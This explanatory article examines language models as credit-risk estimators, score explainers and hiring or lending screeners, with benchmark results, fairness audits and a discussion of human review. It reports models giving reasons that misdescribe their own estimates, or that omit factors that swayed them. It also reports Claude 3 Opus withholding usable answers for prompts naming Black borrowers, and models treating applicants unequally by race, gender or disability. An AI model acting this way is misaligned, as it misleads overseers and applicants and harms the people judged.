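A lender usually needs a probability of default, because an applicant who is too risky for one loan may be a good customer for a smaller or more expensive one. Lenders have long estimated this probability from their own records. A chatbot will also produce a percentage for any file it receives, along with a paragraph of reasons.

### How a scorecard works

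A credit scorecard is a formula whose weights software has fitted to the lender's past loans. The usual method, logistic regression, adds up the weights to get the logarithm of the odds of default. Suppose one lender's records produce this formula for the probability of default, p, where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.4 + 0.8 × (late payment in the past year) + 0.5 × (debts above 40% of income)

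An applicant with no late payments and no high debts has an estimated risk of about 8%. A late payment raises it to 17%, and having high debts as well raises it to 25%. Many lenders now use gradient boosting, which combines hundreds of small decision trees and often predicts better, but it learns from the same kind of records.

The estimates also need to be calibrated, so that among 1,000 borrowers with an estimate of 8%, about 80 default. In the simulated loans of *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a calibrated model predicted average default rates of 8.7% to 9.2% over five runs, and the actual rates were 8.6% to 9.1%. A model that gave everybody 9% would match the average too, so a lender also sorts borrowers by predicted risk and compares the predicted and actual default rates in each tenth. The average gap was at most half a percentage point in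 the simulated loans, and between 2 and 5 points in real data on home-equity credit.

Purpose-built credit models can give inaccurate probabilities. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built one that ranked borrowers very well, but its probabilities were off by about 12 percentage points on average. They attributed this partly to a training method that improves the ranking of defaulters but makes the probabilities less accurate. They had not applied the usual remedy, which is to adjust the scores to match outcomes on loans held back from training.

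Without records of the lender's past loans, a chatbot has only general knowledge from its training data, such as that late payments and heavy debts are bad signs. That knowledge helps it rank applicants sensibly but doesn't include how often this lender's borrowers default.

### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose a loan earns the lender $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

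800 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, so p = 800 / 6,800 ≈ 11.8%

If the model says 8%, the lender should make the loan. But suppose the true risk is 14%.

Expected result at 8%: 0.92 × 800 − 0.08 × 6,000 = +$256

Expected result at 14%: 0.86 × 800 − 0.14 × 6,000 = −$152

On 1,000 such loans, the lender expects to gain $256,000 but loses about $152,000. If the model makes the opposite mistake and estimates a risk of 14% when the true risk is 8%, the lender turns down a loan that would have earned it $256 on average, and the applicant goes without the loan.

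A lender can't check an individual estimate afterward, because the borrower either repays or defaults, and neither outcome reveals the original probability. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating companies whose true default probabilities they could calculate. They described each company in a short memo. One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing. The company's true default probability is 12.3%, so with the payoffs above, refusing the loan is narrowly the better choice. An estimate of 11% would lead the lender to approve it.

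The test covered 16 models, each given 25 earlier memos and their outcomes with every case. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true default probabilities on average. A current general-purpose model can therefore compete with specialised ones at this task when it has past outcomes to learn from, at least in a simulation. Most of the models with the best accuracy for their price were specialised decision models such as Jev.

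Without outcome data to calibrate them, a model's estimates can be far too high or too low overall. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used a simple prompt to have a GPT model act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict the return on the loan. The raw predictions were less accurate than assuming the average return for every loan. The researchers then rescaled them to fit actual returns, which corrected their level but could not add information about which loans would do better. The rescaled predictions explained 1.97% of the variation in returns, compared with 3.48% for gradient boosting.

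### Tests against credit models

Most studies use AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a model ranks borrowers. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every estimate leaves AUC unchanged, so AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the estimates match actual default rates.

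*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used about 396,000 loans from the US online lender LendingClub to compare three small open language models with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. LightGBM trained on 80% of the loans, and all four models were tested on the rest. The language models got the same 21 facts about each test loan but no examples (zero-shot). At ranking the loans by risk, LightGBM scored 0.73, Gemma-2-9B 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

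*Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?* (Beas and Díaz, 2024), an earlier working paper from Chile's financial regulator, found a larger gap. It covered 10,000 borrowers from Chilean banks, 10% of whom defaulted. The researchers turned ten facts about each borrower, such as whether they had recently fallen behind on payments, into sentences. LightGBM scored 0.82 and zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 0.69. The best result from prompting alone was 0.75, from GPT-4o with five examples and 20 borrowers per request. Telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step and take its time, and that the analysis mattered for the user's career, did not clearly improve its score.

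*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan applications from Ghana (614), Germany (1,000) and the United States (1,451), scoring them by F1 averaged over approvals and refusals. With the default input format and no examples, none of the models beat a basic logistic regression. On the US data, seven models beat a rule that gives every applicant the same answer, but only one did on the Ghanaian data and none did on the German data. Two models trained for finance had no clear advantage.

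The input format also affected the results, even with the same facts. One format listed "age is 32, sex is female", while another began "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". No format was best in every country. Adding two to eight examples improved F1 by 5% to 60%, depending on the data and format, though some starting scores were very low. The test sets were small, with about 120 applicants for Ghana, so minor differences between models mean little.

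All of these language models are now old. In the more recent *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit-card clients and 12 examples with known outcomes. It scored 0.72, while a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.79 after training on 24,000 clients. Telling the model to act as a random forest made no significant difference. The researchers tested only one language model and turned off its extended thinking, so a newer model that reasons before answering might do better.

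Sonnet 5 caught 47% of the defaulters and the forest caught 37%, which Datta and Prahallad treat as an advantage of the language model. But Sonnet 5 also flagged more clients, about 20% compared with about 12% for the forest, so much of the difference probably comes from a lower cut-off. When the researchers oversampled defaulters to give them more weight in the forest's training, the forest caught 56% of defaulters in a larger test. Just over half of its flags were correct, about the same share as for Sonnet 5.

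Adding the forest's probability to the prompt raised Sonnet 5's AUC to 0.78, but adding Sonnet 5's answer to the forest's data changed nothing. A lender that already has a good credit model would therefore gain little from a chatbot that reads the same table of figures.

| Test | Language model | AUC | Credit model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, no examples | 0.67 | 0.73 |
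| Beas and Díaz | GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Beas and Díaz | GPT-4o, five examples | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Beas and Díaz | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Datta and Prahallad | Claude Sonnet 5, 12 examples | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Datta and Prahallad | Claude Sonnet 5, with the forest's probability | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The default rate was 10% in the Chilean sample, about 20% for the LendingClub loans and 22% among the card clients. Without information about which group an applicant belongs to, a chatbot can't estimate the level of risk accurately, even if it ranks applicants well. The examples in a prompt can also skew its estimates. Half of the 12 examples that Datta and Prahallad supplied were defaulters, more than twice the real share.

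### Where fine-tuning and text helped

Beas and Díaz fine-tuned GPT-3.5, continuing its training on 1,000 borrowers with known outcomes, and its AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.80, close to LightGBM's. Most of the original gap between the two models therefore came from GPT-3.5's lack of past cases. A lender with enough records to fine-tune a language model could also train LightGBM, which is cheaper to run and did slightly better.

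The fine-tuned model's probabilities would still have needed correction. Half of the 1,000 borrowers used for training had defaulted, compared with 10% in the full sample, so the odds of default were nine times as high in the training data. A model that learned this data perfectly would estimate a 50% risk for a borrower whose true risk was 10%. The same applies to LightGBM trained on those borrowers. A simple formula reverses the distortion, but AUC would not show whether it had been applied.

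Pretrained models can estimate credit risk well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared conventional credit models with pretrained systems such as TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Like chatbots, these systems learn from a large, general collection of data, but theirs consists of tables, many of them artificial, and they use the lender's own past cases when they make a prediction. They performed best on average, with the largest gains where the lender had few loans or few defaults.

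Language models should help more when the loan file contains text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,460 loans to small Chinese businesses. ChatGPT rewrote the loan officers' written assessments as lists of factors for and against repayment, and a separate model, trained on past outcomes, made the predictions. That model's AUC was 0.616 from the figures alone, 0.667 with the officers' text and 0.710 with ChatGPT's version.

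On another measure, which puts more weight on finding the rare defaulters, the officers' own text scored 0.203 and ChatGPT's scored 0.099. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT softened the wording and removed differences between the descriptions of risky and safe borrowers. Only 60 borrowers defaulted, so both comparisons are uncertain. Using the original and rewritten text together did better than using either alone in most of the tests, so a lender could keep both.

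### What feature attribution measures

US law requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. With a simple scorecard, lenders can read the reasons from the formula. For a more complex model, lenders often use feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score.

The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. If a lender's average risk estimate is 9% and one applicant gets 14%, SHAP divides the 5-point difference among the facts in the applicant's file. Late payments might add 7 points, high debts might add 2, and a good income might subtract 4. To find these numbers, software replaces some of the applicant's details with other borrowers' and records how the estimate changes. Because the effect of one fact can depend on the others, the software repeats this with different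 combinations and averages the results.

SHAP works on a chatbot too, but it is slow. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 calls to the language model to explain its estimate for each loan, or 110,000 calls per model for the 250 loans they examined.

SHAP also describes only what the model used, which may differ from what made the borrower risky. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a previous default ranked 16th out of 17 features, probably because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on SHAP alone would leave out the previous default even if it was the reason for the poor grade. A second attribution method, LIME, agreed with SHAP on eight of the ten most important features but ranked them differently. A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and SHAP is therefore evidence of a problem but doesn't prove one.

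### Reasons for the model's own estimate

AlMarri and colleagues found that their language models and LightGBM relied on many of the same facts, such as income and interest rate. All three language models relied most on the letter grade that LendingClub, the lender, had already assigned. Part of their success therefore came from repeating the lender's risk assessment, and they might do worse on applications without a grade.

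The length of the loan was also important to LightGBM's predictions, while the language models gave it little or no weight. Lenders learn this kind of pattern from their records, and general advice about credit may not mention it.

The researchers then asked each model whether a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment more or less likely. All three answered that it makes repayment less likely. That is sensible as advice about lending, but SHAP showed that Gemma-2-9B had counted high ratios in the applicant's favour, so its answer misdescribed its own estimates. Because the question was general, this test doesn't show how often the models' reasons for individual loans were wrong.

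A model's stated reasons can also omit something that affected its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for features of loan applications that changed a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. Signs of the applicant's language proficiency had this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Gemma models, and a formal tone had it in both Gemma models. Someone reading the reasoning would see a discussion of the applicant's finances, but not that the writing style had mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned most of the features tested, but they still influenced its decisions.

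These failures are possible because a language model explains its estimate without looking up a record of how it reached that estimate. High debt is a plausible reason for refusing almost any loan, so the model will often cite it whether or not it affected the estimate.

Expert reviewers can miss a mismatch between a model's explanation and the information it used. Beas and Díaz had a credit specialist with more than 25 years' experience rate 100 explanations from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and told him that a junior analyst had written them. He gave them an average of 5.5 out of 7. He could check the explanations against the borrower's data, but not against what the model had used.

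Some explanations misstated the borrower's record. In one, the first reason for predicting default was a payment more than 90 days late, but the cited field showed there had been none. The borrower had fallen behind by 61 to 89 days, so the prediction may still have been reasonable. The explanation's later statement that a value of 1 in that field would have meant a higher risk contradicts its claim that the borrower already had the problem. Software could catch the false claim by comparing each cited fact with the record.

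*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) mainly concerns racial disparities, but it also compares models' reasons for refusing mortgages with those of real lenders. Four small open models were given applications from 8,373 people whom lenders had refused and chose from nine standard reasons for refusal. Their choices matched the lenders' reasons poorly. Much of this mismatch was unavoidable because the list included credit history and employment history, but the prompt had no information about either. Even a larger model could have picked those reasons only by guessing. The prompt should have offered only reasons that the supplied data could support.

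### Explaining another model's score

A lender can avoid some of these problems by letting a credit model estimate the risk and using a chatbot only to explain the score. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The credit models were a logistic regression and a gradient-boosting model, both trained on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features each.

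In the first version, the prompt contained the credit model's ranking of the features for one borrower, and the language model only had to repeat it. Of 3,000 answers, 2,999 were exactly right. The other changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. This tested only copying, since the researchers did not ask the model to write prose, such as a letter to an applicant.

In the second version, the prompt contained the borrower's details and the predicted probability but no ranking, and the language model had to name the four most important features. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% (4/24) right on average.

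| Language model | Correct for gradient boosting, no examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, the models named less than one of the four correct features on average. Across both credit models, none of their 2,994 usable answers contained all four. The lists still consisted of real features that a loan officer might mention, so a reader would see nothing in them to suggest an error.

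A newer language model would probably not fix this, because the borrower's details and a probability aren't enough to work out how a particular credit model weighs each fact. An experienced human analyst would also have to guess. The lender can solve the problem by calculating the attributions and including them in the prompt.

However, giving a language model the factors behind a score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model, phi-2, the four most important factors behind one applicant's score and whether each raised or lowered the estimated risk. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but phi-2's explanation omitted it. The explanation instead attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income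 and business plans, all of which had slightly lowered the estimate.

An applicant who believed this explanation might wait for a higher salary or drop the business plan, even though asking for a smaller loan would probably have helped more. This is a single case from a very small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. The copying test suggests that a larger model would be less likely to reverse the factors it received.

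Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks on an explanation before anyone sees it. Every factor it names must be on the supplied list, the direction it states for each must match the attribution, and it must include the most important factor. Their example fails all three. When an explanation fails, the software can replace it with a fixed sentence, such as "The amount you asked to borrow increased our estimate of the risk."

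## Group disparities and repeated rejection

A lender can give every refused applicant an accurate reason and still refuse one group far more often than another. Nobody can see this disparity in a single file, so auditors have to compare outcomes across many applicants.

### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure in US hiring is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a model shortlists 30% of Black applicants and 42% of white applicants:

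30% / 42% ≈ 0.71

Under the four-fifths guideline, US regulators treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination if chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference between selection rates of 30% and 42% is not statistically significant by the usual standard with 100 applicants in each group, but it is with 200. Employers with few applicants may therefore learn little from the ratio. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an audit in which the ratio showed some disparities, but too imprecisely to support strong conclusions.

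Combining data from several jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs. The first job's model selects 60% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white ones, and the second job's model selects 30% and 50%. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 45%, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1 overall, but it is 0.6 for the second job.

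*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the records of pymetrics, the vendor whose purpose-built hiring software Stanford HAI described. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 11% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8. Those positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

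A low ratio doesn't establish the cause, because real groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by giving the model applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of identity.

### The studies of 2024

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarise an experiment they published in 2024. They put names associated with Black or white men or women on 554 résumés and had three models compare the résumés with 571 job descriptions. For each description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés, then tested whether one group appeared too often. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. In comparisons between Black men and white men, white men's names always had the advantage.

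The 85% is the share of tests that favoured white names, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The models were embedding models rather than chatbots. They turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can calculate how similar two texts are. The white names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names. The researchers chose them that way to reflect the US population, but some of the difference in results may come from how common the names were rather than from race.

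Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested general-purpose models on mortgage applications. They took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

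On average, the chatbot approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for interest at a credit score of 654. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

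A lender that applied the four-fifths guideline from employment to these approvals would miss the disparity. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 91% of the applications, which implies about 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold, although the model refused Black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants.

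Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, so anyone checking only their approval decisions would have found no disparity.

Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly all prompts that described a white borrower but to only 74% of those that described a Black borrower, even after up to ten attempts. When it gave no usable answer, its response often objected to the inclusion of race. A pipeline that treated a missing answer as a loan denial would have further disadvantaged Black borrowers.

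### Hiring tests on newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level US jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each applicant. Each model judged four pairs per job, or 24,024 pairs in total.

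GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap.

The gender results changed in the same direction. The table shows five of the models. Positive numbers mean an advantage for white or male names.

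| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

One 2023 model can't represent its whole generation, so the evidence about newer models is much stronger than the evidence that they differ from older ones. As Gao and colleagues point out, a reversed gap is still unequal treatment.

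Other recent audits have mostly found only small remaining gaps in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran reported a null result. In the Wharton audit of 11 models, women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men with the same qualifications. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) found very small race and gender effects in three current models, even when the researchers made the candidates weaker or added language about "culture fit". The researchers had first confirmed that the models could tell good candidates from poor ones, so the small effects were not due to models ignoring the résumés.

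Training probably explains much of the reversal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. Post-training increased the advantage of Black and female candidates about fivefold. Across all the post-trained models tested, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical white candidates, and women were 13% more likely to be chosen than men.

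Before post-training, however, the models barely responded to qualifications either. The weight they gave to qualifications rose three- to fivefold after post-training, so part of the increase in the weight given to race and gender may come from the models starting to use the candidate's profile at all.

The post-trained models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, and post-training had made this penalty about 2.5 times as large. In the one model family with fully public training data, safety examples that supported equality for disabled people were 40% less common than those about race. This fits the result but doesn't prove that the shortage caused it. An employer that tests only for race and gender bias would miss this penalty.

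### Salaries and descriptions

The results for women are less reassuring when models estimate pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.

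The male version had the higher average estimate for every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides changing the name and pronouns, the researchers had added stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. A human recruiter might also expect different pay for those descriptions.

They therefore tried every combination of name and description on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. With the description held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role and for one in the senior role. The name had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini in either role, so the descriptions may account for that model's whole gap.

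Racial differences varied by model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models, when asked, identified only 8% of the white versions as white.

### Why the results disagree

Model age can explain why GPT-3.5 and later models differ on the same hiring test, but not the mortgage results. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from around the start of 2024, approved Black applicants less often. Claude 3 Haiku, from the same family as Opus, had no significant racial gap in the hiring test.

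In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues also found disparities in mortgage decisions. They submitted each application twice with identical finances, once from a mostly white neighbourhood and once from a mostly minority one. Three of their four small models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. These were the applications that real lenders had refused, so they were probably weak, like those on which Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps.

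| Study | Sign of race | Task | Group with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Name | Matching résumés to jobs | White, in most tests |
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated race | Mortgage terms | White |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Interview, yes or no | Black or neither, from 2024 on |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated race | Hiring | Black, on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Mortgage approval | White, in three of four models |
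| Keita and colleagues | Name and affiliations | Salary estimate | Varied by model |

The gap shrinks when the prompt signals race less clearly. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with a distinctively Black or white name, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3 and its interest gap from 0.35 points to 0.10. When they used only the applicant's city, the interest gap fell to 0.06 and the approval gap was no longer significant.

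The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. Stating applicants' race helped Black applicants in hiring but hurt them in lending. This may be because developers have trained models more thoroughly against bias in hiring, though these studies don't test that. Running the same current models on both tasks, with the same signs of race, would help show whether the task causes the difference.

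Bias can also enter at a minor step in the pipeline. *MortarBench* (2026) asked seven models which deposits in a mortgage applicant's bank statement could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people or companies with English names, and the rate for non-English names was about 58 percentage points higher. Models from Chinese developers did the same with Chinese names. The description of each deposit gave only a name, so the question encouraged guessing. Ordinary software could answer the question if a field showed the sending bank's country.

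### What an instruction to be unbiased changes

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

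Later results are much less encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues tried prompts that mildly warned the models against bias, explicitly told them to ignore demographics, or assigned them a role. None reduced the disparities consistently, and some made them worse. Anti-bias prompts also widened the racial gap in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for refusal, a reason that gives applicants nothing specific to dispute.

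Keita and colleagues partly tested the same idea with their senior HR expert role, because the prompt said the expert had received fairness training. The salary gap between men and women was smaller in that role for three models but larger for two. For Llama it rose from $2,082 to $2,715, though some of those answers came from a separate run. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once they added realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

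An employer or lender therefore has to measure the gap with and without the instruction, using its own model, prompt and task.

Removing demographic information from the prompt is often more dependable than telling the model to ignore it. After Bowen and colleagues accounted for credit risk, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates for 1,000 real loans showed a significant racial gap only when the prompt included the applicant's actual race. Ordinary software can delete race, names and pronouns before the model receives a file.

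In tests for the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), removing the gender field reduced most models' slight preference for women but did not eliminate it, probably because the names remained. Even without names, a women's college or a professional association can reveal an applicant's gender. Wilson and Caliskan argue that removing every such clue is infeasible and sometimes undesirable, because some are also achievements relevant to the job.

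### When ten employers make one decision

Equal treatment of groups doesn't prevent the same individuals from failing everywhere. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers and each rejects 70% of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the share of applicants rejected by all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

If all ten use the same model in the same way and get the same answer, the share is 70%. Each employer still accepts 30% of its applicants in both cases, so no employer would notice the difference from its own records. If five employers share one decision and the other five decide independently, the share is 0.7 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 11.8%.

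The best evidence from real hiring comes from the pymetrics records, but that software did not use language models. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by their game results. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022.

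Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions were independent, roughly 3% and 0.02% of these applicants would have been rejected from every position. These estimates ignore that some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found significantly more repeated rejection than independence would predict.

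A likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Different employers therefore judged applicants on the same data, and some used the same classifier.

The researchers contrast this with a field experiment in which about 83,000 fictitious applications went to large US companies. Repeated rejection was as common there as it would be if employers decided independently. But the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that decide separately will tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics data include no measure of job performance, so deserved rejections cannot be separated from mistakes.

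However, the software would have passed the rejected applicants for some other jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its classifiers, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation of people applying to related positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

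### Different models with the same mistakes

Employers may not avoid this by choosing different language models, because the models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

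More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes at each employer but be more likely to make them about the same people.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the employers used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and all the simulated employers had the same job description. Real employers with different needs would probably agree less often.

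Shared models also have some advantages for applicants once the simulation includes hiring. Employers that all want the same person can't all hire her, so the rest hire people further down their lists. When every employer used the same model, the people who found jobs got ones they preferred more, because the top candidates had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random, which helps people who can't apply widely. But the applicants whom human raters considered best were less likely to find a job than when employers used different models.

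These benefits depend on employers returning to candidates they passed over. An employer that automatically sends a rejection to everyone below the cut-off may instead advertise the job again.

Shared models can also spread a bias against a group. Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination in hiring is concentrated among a minority of employers, so someone rejected by one of them may be judged fairly by the next. This is less likely for a disabled applicant if the next employer's model penalizes disability in the same way.

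## Human review of the model's output

Organisations often answer worries about errors and bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much that person's review protects applicants depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time they have and what they are free to change.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model reports that the programmer's résumé contains no evidence of SQL. To catch a mistake, the recruiter needs the original résumé, because a summary by the same model may repeat the mistake. She also needs a defined check, such as searching each résumé for database work before rejecting an applicant for lacking SQL. If her instructions are only to "review the output", she will probably judge whether it sounds reasonable, which won't distinguish a false finding about SQL from a true one.

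Checking 20,000 files at ten minutes each takes about 3,330 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. An organisation that adopted a model to avoid that work has a reason to allow less time for it. During the Veterans Affairs contract reviews, some staff had only hours to check hundreds of contracts.

The reviewer must also know which statements came from a model and have the authority to overrule them. The acting head of the humanities endowment didn't know that ChatGPT had written DOGE's reasons and couldn't overrule most of them. The chief constable of West Midlands Police didn't know that his staff had used Copilot.

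### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias can affect careful people, because trusting a machine that is usually right is partly reasonable. If a model is right about 97 files in 100, a reviewer can check dozens in a row without finding an error. Checking then seems like wasted effort, and she may skim the file that contains a mistake.

The model's answer also affects what a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who has just read that an applicant lacks testing experience may notice the jobs that didn't involve testing and pass over the one that did. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in the summary prompts the reviewer to look for the missing fact.

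Asking the model to explain itself is only a partial remedy. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and others in which the benefit depended on the type of explanation. One of the studies found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult.

### Recruiters with a biased assistant

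Wilson and colleagues also tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview.

Of the five applicants, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had similar qualifications, which the researchers confirmed by having other people rate the work histories. The fifth had a résumé for a different occupation. All five had men's names, and the 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

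Participants first chose without any AI recommendations. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations that treated the groups equally, moderately favoured one group, or included only that group. The researchers simulated these recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real embedding models had ranked the résumés.

Participants who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to pick more from one group than the other. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white applicants.

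| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

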